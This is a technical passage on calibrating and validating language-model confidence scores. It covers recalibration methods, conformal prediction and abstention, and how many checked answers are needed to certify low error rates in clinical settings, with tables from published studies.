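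Using the correct prior reduced the ECE to as little as 0.04, but this is less impressive than it looks because length normalization pulls confidence toward the base rate. The method divides the evidence by the number of tokens and leaves the prior at full strength. If 10% of claims are true, the prior log-odds are −2.20. The heparin claim's normalized evidence of 0.1 then gives a confidence of 0.11, while the full evidence of 1.2 would give 0.27. Answering 0.10 every time would give an ECE of zero without distinguishing true claims from false ones.

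### Claims and prompts outside the test

The false statements in the source dataset are often easier to spot than a language model's own mistakes. For most topics, the dataset's creators replaced the correct detail with a random one, such as giving hydrogen an atomic number of 34. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested supervised probes on this dataset and on models' own answers to trivia questions. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy at the best layer was 0.83 on the original statements and 0.59 on the model's own answers. The second test was deliberately harder, because they chose questions that the model got right about half the time. The contrastive posterior hasn't had a comparable test. Applying Bayes' rule also requires false claims that resemble the ones a system will meet, and a prompt announcing a false statement may favor deliberate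 falsehoods over honest mistakes.

Long answers would worsen the problem with length normalization. If the evidence for a claim stays at 1.2 but the claim grows to 60 tokens, its confidence falls to 0.505. Splitting a report into short claims would avoid this, although a claim may not be clear enough to score without its context.

None of the six topics is medicine, law or engineering. For medicine, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) already provides a suitable test set, with more than 2,900 true or false statements, such as that a drug treats a particular condition. It also has 478 statements about invented entities, which a model can't know to be true or false. A good confidence score should stay near the prior for these, but the posterior could instead shift with how plausible an invented name sounds.

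The choice of prompts also affects the results. Using one pair of prompts instead of five lowered the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.673. Writing the prompts in the language of the claim raised the AUROC of base models on the seven other languages from 0.715 to 0.733, but also raised their ECE from 0.126 to 0.145. All five pairs are close paraphrases that announce a true or a false statement. A builder could instead contrast an encyclopedia entry with a list of common misconceptions, which might better resemble the mistakes a language model makes.

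## Recalibrating scores with labelled answers

The contrastive posterior needs no labeled answers, but it does need a guess at the share of true claims. Recalibration is simpler for a builder who can get a few hundred answers checked. It sets the confidence in a new answer to the fraction of checked answers with similar scores that were right. The score can be a likelihood, a density or a distance, because it is only used to sort the answers, and the fractions come from the labels.

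### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Platt scaling turns a score s into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

A program picks the a and b that minimize the log-loss on the labelled answers. This is logistic regression with one input. Suppose the scores are log-densities of hidden states and the fit gives a = 0.1 and b = 2. A log-density of −20 then becomes a confidence of 0.50, −5 becomes 0.82 and −40 becomes 0.12. If the score is a distance, where higher values mean less trust, a would normally be negative.

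If the score c is already between 0 and 1, the usual input is its log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)). *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this input to correct token probabilities, agreement between samples, and the confidence that readers infer from phrases such as "I believe".

Temperature scaling leaves out b and divides the log-odds by a single number T. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, but 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is. If answers with a score of 0.9 are right only 20% of the time, temperature scaling can't bring their confidence below 0.5. This limit doesn't apply when T divides every token's logit before the softmax. If one token has a probability of 0.6 and four others have 0.1 each, a temperature of 2 lowers the 0.6 to 0.38.

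A comparison in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) shows the limit. The scores were confidences that small models stated in their answers. Half the labeled answers were used for fitting and the other half for measuring the ECE. Histogram binning (the last column) replaces each score with the accuracy of the answers in its bin.

| Model and dataset | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
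| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

On the first two datasets, *Wired for Overconfidence* reports an ECE of about 0.30 after temperature scaling. The ECE would be the same if every confidence had moved to 0.5 and about 20% of the answers were right. On MMLU, where the ECE was much smaller before recalibration, temperature scaling was the best of the four methods and histogram binning made the ECE worse.

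Platt scaling also tends to do best in other comparisons. Yeh and colleagues found it consistently better than the other three methods for their scores. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that temperature scaling was generally ineffective, while isotonic regression and histogram binning came close to Platt scaling because training data was plentiful.

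### Isotonic regression on eight answers

Isotonic regression requires only that confidence never falls as the score rises, not that it follows an S-shaped curve. Among all maps that meet this requirement, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the labelled answers. The standard procedure sorts the answers by score, starts with each outcome as its own estimate, and averages neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group has the lower estimate.

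Here are eight answers with invented log-densities:

| Log-density | Outcome | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −40 | 0 | 0 |
| −36 | 1 | 0.33 |
| −31 | 0 | 0.33 |
| −27 | 0 | 0.33 |
| −22 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −18 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −11 | 1 | 1 |
| −5 | 1 | 1 |

The answer at −36 was right and the one at −31 was wrong, so the procedure merges them into a group with an average of 0.5. The next answer, at −27, was also wrong, and its value of 0 is below 0.5, so it joins the group and the average falls to 1/3. The answer at −22 was right and the one at −18 was wrong, so these two merge at 0.5. The estimates now rise from 0 to 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so the procedure stops. A new answer with a log-density of −20 gets an estimate of 0.5.

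The ECE is zero on these eight answers, as it is for any isotonic fit on its own training data. The confidence of 1 is based on two answers. With so few labels, isotonic regression mostly fits noise, whereas Platt scaling estimates only two numbers.

### Better calibration, same ranking

The main limit of recalibration is that a strictly increasing map leaves the AUROC unchanged, because it keeps the answers in the same order (Afrin and Shihab, 2026, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*). Platt scaling with a positive *a* is such a map, so a score with an AUROC of 0.6 still has an AUROC of 0.6 afterward.

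Isotonic regression can change the AUROC slightly because its flat steps turn some ordered pairs into ties. In the example, the AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.84, but only because the procedure used the labels to merge answers that were in the wrong order. If accuracy rises with the score, ties can't raise the expected AUROC on new answers. No function of a single score can separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same score.

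### Token probabilities in mathematics

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and two colleagues (2026) at RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, tested recalibration on math word problems. They used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning and then a final number, which a program compared with the correct one. The problems came from SVAMP (simple arithmetic), GSM8K, and GSMHard (GSM8K problems with larger numbers). SVAMP had 700 labeled problems for fitting and 300 for testing, GSM8K had 7,473 and 1,319, and GSMHard had 919 and 400.

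The main scores average token probabilities over either the whole response or the final number alone. The table gives the ECE of the geometric mean for the whole response and of the arithmetic mean for the final number. The last two columns give the final-number score after recalibration, with the temperature applied to the token scores.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Whole response | Final number | Isotonic | Temperature |
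| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.320 | 0.622 | 0.064 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SVAMP | 0.827 | 0.170 | 0.169 | 0.020 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.092 | 0.218 | 0.074 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSMHard | 0.258 | 0.597 | 0.725 | 0.027 | 0.105 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SVAMP | 0.820 | 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.036 | 0.044 |
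| DeepSeek-R1 8B | GSM8K | 0.650 | 0.219 | 0.304 | 0.012 | 0.071 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | GSMHard | 0.320 | 0.556 | 0.637 | 0.068 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | SVAMP | 0.728 | 0.127 | 0.244 | 0.016 | 0.061 |
| Qwen3 8B | GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3 8B | GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.034 | 0.114 |
| Qwen3 8B | SVAMP | 0.972 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 0.938 | 0.028 | 0.062 | 0.019 | 0.044 |
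| Qwen3 4B | GSMHard | 0.701 | 0.256 | 0.298 | 0.077 | 0.131 |
| Qwen3 4B | SVAMP | 0.943 | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.035 | 0.043 |

The probability of the final number is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right, because the reasoning has already determined the number. For Qwen3 4B on GSM8K, the ECE of 0.062 equals the error rate, as it would if every answer had a confidence of 1. Averaging token probabilities over the whole response helps. Ma and colleagues found that the running average starts out the same for right and wrong responses, then slowly diverges.

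The geometric mean had a lower ECE than the ordinary average in 11 of the 15 cases. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because the geometric mean responds more strongly to a single improbable step, which may be a sign of a mistake. Another explanation is that the geometric mean can never exceed the ordinary average, so it lowers confidence everywhere, and that alone reduces the ECE of an overconfident model.

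Two other scores needed extra computation. P(True) often had a lower ECE than the final number's probability. Appending its true-or-false question to the original response, instead of starting a new prompt, cut the tokens to process by 88%. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network in repeated passes and measures how much the probabilities of the final number change. On GSMHard it had the lowest raw ECE for all five models, at 0.03 to 0.19. But it took about five passes, and Ma and colleagues used 100 labeled examples to choose a dropout rate for each model and dataset.

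These differences in raw ECE matter much less after recalibration. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSMHard, isotonic regression lowered the ECE of the final-number score from 0.622 to 0.064. The full training set isn't necessary, since 50 labeled examples substantially improved calibration for this model on all three datasets. GSMHard needed the fewest examples. At this model's accuracy, 50 random GSMHard answers contain about 32 errors and 50 GSM8K answers only about 9, so overconfidence is easier to measure on GSMHard. Ma and colleagues propose including more wrong answers in the labeled set. A builder who did this would have to reweight the examples to keep the recalibrated scores from being too low.

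Recalibrated scores can have a low ECE and still fail to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The table compares the Brier scores of temperature-scaled scores with those of a constant confidence equal to the model's test-set accuracy.

| Model and dataset | Raw | Temperature | Constant confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.167 | 0.134 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 0.606 | 0.219 | 0.228 |
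| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

The recalibrated score improves on the constant by 8% and 4% for Llama, but not at all for Qwen. Nearly all of the gain from recalibration came from learning how often each model is right on each dataset, which a builder could do by counting correct answers.

### Maps fitted on other questions or models

Labels for one kind of question may not help with another. Ma and colleagues took maps fitted to the final-number score on one dataset or model and applied them to another without refitting. In this table, "Llama" is Llama 3.1 8B, "Qwen" is Qwen3 4B, and a positive change means the map made the ECE worse.

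| Fitted on | Applied to | Raw ECE | Change, isotonic | Change, temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | −0.003 | −0.002 |
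| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | −0.185 | −0.003 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | −0.527 | −0.318 |

A map fitted to Llama on GSMHard assigns low confidence even to high scores, because most high-scoring answers there are wrong. Applied to GSM8K, where 82% of the answers are right, it makes the model badly underconfident. A map fitted on GSM8K and applied to GSMHard leaves an ECE of 0.413, compared with 0.064 for a map fitted on GSMHard itself.

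The worst result came from applying Qwen's temperature to Llama on GSM8K. The resulting ECE of 0.824 equals Llama's accuracy, so nearly every answer must have received a confidence close to zero. This probably happened because Qwen's extreme token probabilities needed a temperature of 3.90, while Llama's needed only 1.82. At 3.90, most of Llama's probability would spread over the many thousands of other tokens in its vocabulary.

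Afrin and Shihab studied the same problem for language models that grade other models' answers. They fitted calibration maps in one of eight domains, such as summarization or code, and applied them in another, 1,176 times in all. A Platt map from another domain had a harm rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for a temperature fitted on 16 labels from the new domain.

They also prove that without assumptions about the new domain, no method can guarantee calibration there from unlabeled data. Suppose answers in two hospitals have the same scores, but 75% are right in one and 25% in the other. A program given only the scores must report the same confidence in both, so its confidence will be off by at least 25 percentage points in at least one hospital.

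### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses labeled answers, but it returns a set of answers instead of a probability for each one. It guarantees how often such sets contain the right answer. The most common version, split conformal prediction, takes four steps, illustrated here with nine labeled multiple-choice questions and an allowed error rate α of 0.2.

1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the model badly, such as 1 minus the probability of the option.
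2. Compute the score of the correct option for each labeled question. Sorted, the nine scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85.
3. Multiply 1 − α by the number of labeled questions plus one, and round up. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.60.
4. For a new question, keep every option with a score of at most 0.60.

Suppose the new question asks what reverses heparin, and the model gives protamine 0.50, vitamin K 0.41, plasma 0.06 and aspirin 0.03. The scores are 0.50, 0.59, 0.94 and 0.97, so the set contains protamine and vitamin K.

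The guarantee assumes that the nine labeled questions and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The score of the new question's correct option is then equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted. In eight of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the correct option at least 80% of the time.

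This argument holds even if the score is poor, though a better score makes the sets smaller. With random numbers as scores, the sets would still contain the correct option 80% of the time, but they would include 3.2 of the four options on average.

The 80% is an average over questions and over random choices of the labeled set, so it doesn't mean that protamine or vitamin K has an 80% chance of being right in this case. It also doesn't hold for every subgroup. If 90% of the questions concern adults and 10% newborns, sets that contain the right answer for 88% of the adult questions and 8% of the newborn questions still reach 80% overall. Sets with only one option, which a user would trust most, can also be right less than 80% of the time.

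The coverage guarantee breaks when the questions come from a different population, and it can also break when the system runs the model differently. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models under 12 combinations of temperature and numerical precision. One test aimed for 90% coverage on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. Thresholds fitted under those settings gave 90.2% coverage, but thresholds fitted under the other settings gave 63.9% on average and 50.8% at worst, even though the questions and the trained models were the same.

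A low temperature pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1, so when a model is wrong, the correct option's score often exceeds a threshold fitted at a higher temperature. As a remedy, Doula and Mühlhäuser consider fitting a threshold under every setting and using the largest. This preserves the guarantee in each setting but makes the sets larger.

### Conformal abstention

Prediction sets suit multiple-choice questions. For free text, nobody can list every possible answer, and a set of several long answers isn't much use to a clinician. Conformal abstention instead sets a threshold on an uncertainty score, and the system responds "I don't know" when the score exceeds it.

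An early version of conformal abstention, by Yadkori and colleagues in 2024, limits the probability that the system answers a question and gets it wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that users care about the error rate among the answers they receive. A system that answers 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong still meets a 10% limit, because its wrong answers make up only 10% of all questions.

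Xu and colleagues give two guarantees. They set the threshold at a chosen quantile of the uncertainty scores of n labeled answers, which ensures that the system answers at least a fraction 1 − α of new questions. Bayes' rule then gives a lower bound on the accuracy of those answers:

P(correct given answered) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

Here c is the number of correct answers among the n labeled answers, and 1 − β is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the threshold keeps. Suppose 400 of 999 labeled answers are correct, the system answers half of all questions, and the threshold keeps at least 80% of the correct answers. The bound is 0.80 / 0.501 × 0.40, or about 0.64.

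This second guarantee is weaker than it appears, because the proof treats the sample's share of correct answers, c/n, as the model's true accuracy. With 999 answers, the standard error of that share is about 0.015. If the true accuracy were 0.37 instead of 0.40, the same calculation would give 0.59.

The bound rises when the score ranks correct answers higher, so most of the method is devoted to computing the score. Xu and colleagues start from the idea that a model draws its factual knowledge mainly from its MLP blocks, which update each token's hidden state at every layer. For each token, they measure how much these updates contribute to the hidden state, how far the state's direction turns, and how closely that direction aligns with the average directions for correct and incorrect answers.

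The method then computes two Mahalanobis distances from these measurements, one to the tokens of correct answers and one to those of incorrect answers. An ensemble of decision trees combines both distances with the token's original probability to produce an adjusted probability. The perplexity of the adjusted probabilities is the uncertainty score for the whole response.

The test covered six datasets and three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC for Gemma 3 4B. "Token distance" is the average relative Mahalanobis distance that Vazhentsev and colleagues proposed, without their regression.

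| Dataset | Geometry method | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Token distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| SimpleQuestions | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| SciQ | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Under conformal abstention, 75.0% of the answers given were correct on average, the highest figure among the methods compared. The comparison in the table gives the new method an advantage, because it was trained on graded answers from each dataset and the token probabilities and semantic entropy weren't.

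Guarantees for free text also depend on exchangeability, and *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) advises against quoting certified risk bounds without that assumption. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) examines a related method that deletes doubtful claims from a response. The method's guarantee was unreliable when the labeled claims came from GPT-4 and the new claims came from a different model.

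A hypothesis test offers another kind of guarantee. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, collect the entropies of the model's next-token probabilities during correct answers, and flag a new answer whose mean and maximum entropy are unusually high by comparison. They bound the rate of false alarms by

exp(−2m(μ − μ₀)² / (ln d)²)

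for an answer of m tokens and a vocabulary of d, where μ₀ is the mean entropy in correct answers and μ is a higher value that sets the threshold. With 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a margin of 0.5, the bound is 0.69, too high to be useful. The proof also assumes that the entropies within an answer are independent. And like a p-value, even a tight bound isn't the probability that a flagged answer is wrong.

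### What exactness adds once there are labels

A cruder score recalibrated with the same labels gets every guarantee that an exact likelihood does. Suppose one program computes a normalized log-density and another leaves out the normalizing constant, as an energy-based model does. Platt scaling absorbs the difference in its intercept b, isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, and a conformal threshold shifts by the same constant, so all three methods give the same result for both programs.

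Exact likelihoods still have practical advantages because they need no sampling and give the same score every time. A VAE's lower bound can rank two answers in the wrong order, and recalibrating the scores with an increasing function can't correct the ranking.

After recalibration, a score's usefulness depends mostly on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose half the answers are right, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. Perfect recalibration then gives a Brier score of about 0.242 at an AUROC of 0.6, barely better than the 0.250 from always giving a confidence of 0.5, and about 0.128 at an AUROC of 0.9. The exact density over answer meanings that Phillips and colleagues fitted had an AUROC of at most 0.62 for correctness, so recalibrating it with labelled answers could make it calibrated but not very informative.

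Someone with a fixed number of labeled answers may therefore do better to use most of them to improve the score. Xu and colleagues used 80% of theirs to build the score, 10% to set the threshold, and 10% for testing.

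## Validating the estimate for safety-critical use

Recalibration can give an answer a confidence of 0.999. Before a hospital acts on that number, someone has to show that only about one in a thousand such answers is wrong. A few hundred checked answers are often enough to fit a recalibration curve, but far too few to show this.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a pharmacist's review has a loss of 1, and a wrong answer that reaches a patient has a loss of 1,000. If an answer has probability p of being correct, accepting it has an expected loss of 1,000 × (1 − p), and referring it to the pharmacist has a loss of 1. Accepting is better only when p is above 0.999. More generally, if the loss from an error is C times the loss from a referral, the threshold is 1 − 1/C.

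This calculation assumes that the pharmacist is always right. If the pharmacist gets 1% of the referred questions wrong, the expected loss from a referral is 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11 units, and the threshold falls to 0.989. The pharmacist's error rate has to be measured on the questions the system would refer, which may be harder than the pharmacist's usual work.

*Pinocchio* (2026) presents a confidence estimator for models that expose only their text. Its finance example assumes that a senior analyst's review costs $50 and an automated answer costs $0.50. If a wrong answer led to a trading loss of $50,000, a figure invented here, the system should answer on its own only when its confidence is above 1 − 49.50/50,000, which is again about 0.999.

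Weighting every error equally is often too crude. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compares a language model with two intensive care clinicians at predicting which patients will lose blood supply to part of the brain after a hemorrhage. The most dangerous error is false reassurance, which is a low-risk rating for a patient who later develops the condition. The model's rate of false reassurance was 3.3% to 11.7%, depending on the phase of illness, and the clinicians' rates were 11.7% to 23.3%. The model did better mainly because it gave a low-risk rating in only 22% of its evaluations, compared with about 40% for the clinicians. A builder could therefore set a higher confidence threshold for "low risk" than for "high risk".

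The model's stated confidence would not have supported such a threshold, because it averaged about 74 out of 100 for correct predictions and 73 for incorrect ones. About a quarter of the predictions with a confidence of 75 or more were wrong. Those predictions were not badly calibrated, but their error rate was far above one in a thousand.

### What an average hides

With a threshold of 0.999, calibration matters most in a very narrow range, and miscalibration there barely changes the usual metrics. Suppose 5% of a system's answers have a confidence of 0.999 but only 90% of those are right, and all the other answers are perfectly calibrated. The ECE is 0.05 × 0.099, or about 0.005, which would be an excellent result in most papers. The Brier score is only 0.0005 worse than if those answers had the correct confidence of 0.9.

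The system would accept these 500 of the 10,000 answers. The hospital would expect 0.5 errors among them but get 50. If each error carries a loss of 1,000 units, accepting the answers leads to a loss of 50,000 units, compared with 500 for referring them all.

The problem can even fail to show up in the ECE at all, because opposite errors in the same bin cancel. If the bin also held 1,650 answers with a confidence of 0.92, of which 95% were right, its average confidence would equal its accuracy.

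*MedJev* (2026) reports both overall and high-confidence results for a model that chooses among candidate answers about medical images. On 36,286 test cases, the model was right 62.33% of the time and had an ECE of 6.18%. On the most confident 14.4% of cases, its accuracy rose to 92.67%. The confidence is clearly informative, but the model still got about 380 of those 5,200 cases wrong. On average, accepting these cases without review makes sense only if an error is less than about 14 times as bad as a referral.

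Much lower ECEs are possible on easier tasks. In *Unknown is not normal* (2026), language models read clinical notes and record whether each finding is present or absent. The token probabilities of Qwen3.5 9B had an ECE of 0.048, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.002. But the ECE can be 0.002 even if 2% of the claims have a confidence of 0.999 and an accuracy of 90%. A builder who plans to accept answers above a threshold should therefore report both the ECE and the number of errors above that threshold.

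### How many answers to check

If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent answers is (1 − e)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−ne). This falls to 5% when ne is about 3. So if a builder checks n accepted answers and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Each error found raises the number of answers needed:

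| Errors found | Answers needed to show fewer than 1 error in 1,000 | Answers needed to show fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 105,000 |

Only accepted answers need to be checked. If the system accepts 5% of questions, it has to answer 60,000 questions to produce 3,000 accepted answers. At five minutes per answer, checking 3,000 takes 250 hours and checking 30,000 takes 2,500 hours.

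A system that only just meets its target will usually fail this test. If the true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, the chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 answers is only 22%. At 1 in 10,000, it is 74%. A builder who can't count on an error rate well below the target has to plan for a larger sample in advance, because adding answers until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level.

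Trying several thresholds on the same answers and keeping the best one also invalidates the estimate. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* describes a correction that fixes 26 thresholds in advance, from 0.50 to 1.00. For each threshold, it uses an exact binomial test to check whether the error rate among accepted predictions exceeds a chosen budget. It divides the allowed 5% chance of a mistake equally among the 26 tests, then picks the lowest threshold that passes. If none passes, the system accepts no predictions.

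That study uses budgets of 10%, 15% and 20%, and chooses each threshold on 500 cases. With this correction, 500 accepted cases without an error would only show that the error rate is below about 1.2%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 6,250 accepted cases without an error. The abstention method of Xu and colleagues is also far from this range, since on average a quarter of the answers it accepted were wrong.

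A system that passes such a test may still accept answers it should refer, because the test measures only the average error rate of accepted answers. Suppose 9,000 accepted answers have an error rate of 0.01% and 1,000 have a rate of 0.5%. The average is 0.059%, well within a budget of 0.1%. Yet referring the 1,000 riskier answers would add 1,000 units of loss and prevent about five errors, which would add 5,000. Measuring the error rate separately for answers just above the threshold would reveal this problem.

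### Subgroups and shared errors

An average over patients can hide failures in the same way. Suppose 97% of accepted answers concern adults and have an error rate of 0.05%, while the other 3% concern newborns and have an error rate of 1.5%. The overall error rate is 0.094%, so the system meets its target, but each accepted answer about a newborn has an expected loss of 15 units, compared with 1 unit for a referral.

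Finding such a group requires a separate sample of answers about it. A random sample would need about 100,000 accepted answers to include 3,000 about newborns, so it makes more sense to collect those 3,000 deliberately. Testing ten subgroups requires 30,000 answers in total for separate claims about each group, or about 53,000 for 95% confidence that all ten claims hold at once.

If a confidence score is the same for adults and newborns, raising the threshold won't separate them. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) makes this point about any score that doesn't reflect a distinction that matters for correctness. The remedy is to give the confidence estimator more information, such as the patient's age, or to refer the whole group.

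The rule of three also assumes independent answers. Suppose 3,000 answers come from 300 patients with ten questions each, and errors for the same patient have a correlation ρ of 0.5. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per patient. Here the divisor is 5.5, so the sample is equivalent to about 545 independent answers. If it contains no errors, we can conclude only that the error rate is below about 1 in 180.

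The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US medical device regulator, warns that ignoring such repeated measurements can make confidence intervals too narrow. It suggests methods for clustered data, including bootstrap resampling, which repeatedly redraws the sample to see how much a result varies. But a bootstrap can't help when the sample contains no errors, because every redrawn sample will also contain none. A safer approach is to count patients. If none of 300 patients has an error, fewer than about 1% of patients would have one in a similar set of questions.

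Different patients can also share an error if they raise the same difficult question. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm or mismanagement if someone acted on them. On each of the 15 questions where these high-risk errors were most common, between 53% and 97% of the models made one. A validation set that happened to leave out these questions would make almost any of the models look much safer.

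In a study by Wind and colleagues, confidence gave little warning of high-risk errors. They measured confidence by how consistently a model chose the same option across repeated samples, so it isn't a likelihood or a calibrated probability. Without supporting evidence in the prompt, the models' average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers, 86.8% on wrong answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. About two-thirds of the high-risk errors had a confidence of at least 80%. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found a similar problem with self-reported confidence, which was high for 88.4% of the most serious errors.

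Using several models doesn't make their errors independent. In the ensembles that Wind and colleagues tested, all three models picked the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. If three models each got a quarter of the questions wrong independently, all three would be wrong on only 1.6% of questions, and they would pick the same wrong option even less often. A hospital that accepted every unanimous answer would accept all of these shared errors.

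### Labels less reliable than the system

When a system makes one error per thousand answers, labeling mistakes can outnumber the system's errors. Suppose graders wrongly reject 1% of correct answers and miss 20% of incorrect ones. If the true error rate is 0.1%, they will report an error rate of 99.9% × 1% + 0.1% × 80%, or about 1.1%, and about 93% of the errors they report will be correct answers that they wrongly rejected.

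Routine clinical records can be worse than this. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* tested data extraction from radiation oncology notes. A manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine test data didn't match the reviewed values. A system that was always right would seem to be wrong about 7.5% of the time if it were judged against those records.

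Wrongful rejections are fairly easy to correct, because a second expert can review every reported error. Missed errors are harder to find, because nobody rechecks an answer that passed. If graders miss half the errors at random, the builder needs 6,000 clean answers instead of 3,000. If they always miss a certain kind of error, no increase in sample size can make up for it.

That can happen when another language model does the grading. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model it grades, such as treating vitamin K as a reversal agent for heparin, it will pass that mistake every time. Agnimo and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as the judge on three of their four tasks, which is reasonable for comparing estimators but not for certifying an error rate of 0.1%. To certify that rate, experts should label a random sample of accepted answers without seeing the judge's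 verdicts. In the radiology study, a second radiologist relabeled all 200 questions without seeing the first radiologist's labels, which shows how much two experts disagree.

### Token probabilities on 660 patient records

Most tests of confidence use exam questions. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* used 2,487 questions from a US medical exam dataset. Token probabilities had Brier scores from 0.09 for GPT-4o to 0.35 for Gemma 2 9B, better than the confidence the models stated in words. Results like these provide little evidence of how reliable the confidence estimates would be on patient records.

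*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 660 patients at a large US medical center. Physicians had reviewed the charts to determine which patients had sepsis, an arrhythmia or congestive heart failure. The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a paragraph of text and gave it to two models, Mistral 7B Instruct and the chat version of Llama 3 70B.

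They obtained a probability for each diagnosis in three ways. First, they asked the model whether the patient had the condition, with the options "A. Yes" and "B. No", and applied a softmax to the scores of the two options. Second, they asked the model for a percentage. Third, they trained XGBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees, on the model's last hidden states. As a baseline, they trained XGBoost directly on the numbers in the records. They used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the patients, tests on the rest, and repeats until every patient has been in a test set.

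The token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.499 (95% confidence interval 0.478 to 0.519), compared with 0.509 for the stated percentages. Neither could be used to distinguish patients with a diagnosis from patients without it. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Method | Sepsis | Arrhythmia | Heart failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability, Mistral | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
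| Token probability, Llama | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Stated percentage, Mistral | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Stated percentage, Llama | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| XGBoost on hidden states, Mistral | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| XGBoost on hidden states, Llama | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| XGBoost on the records | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

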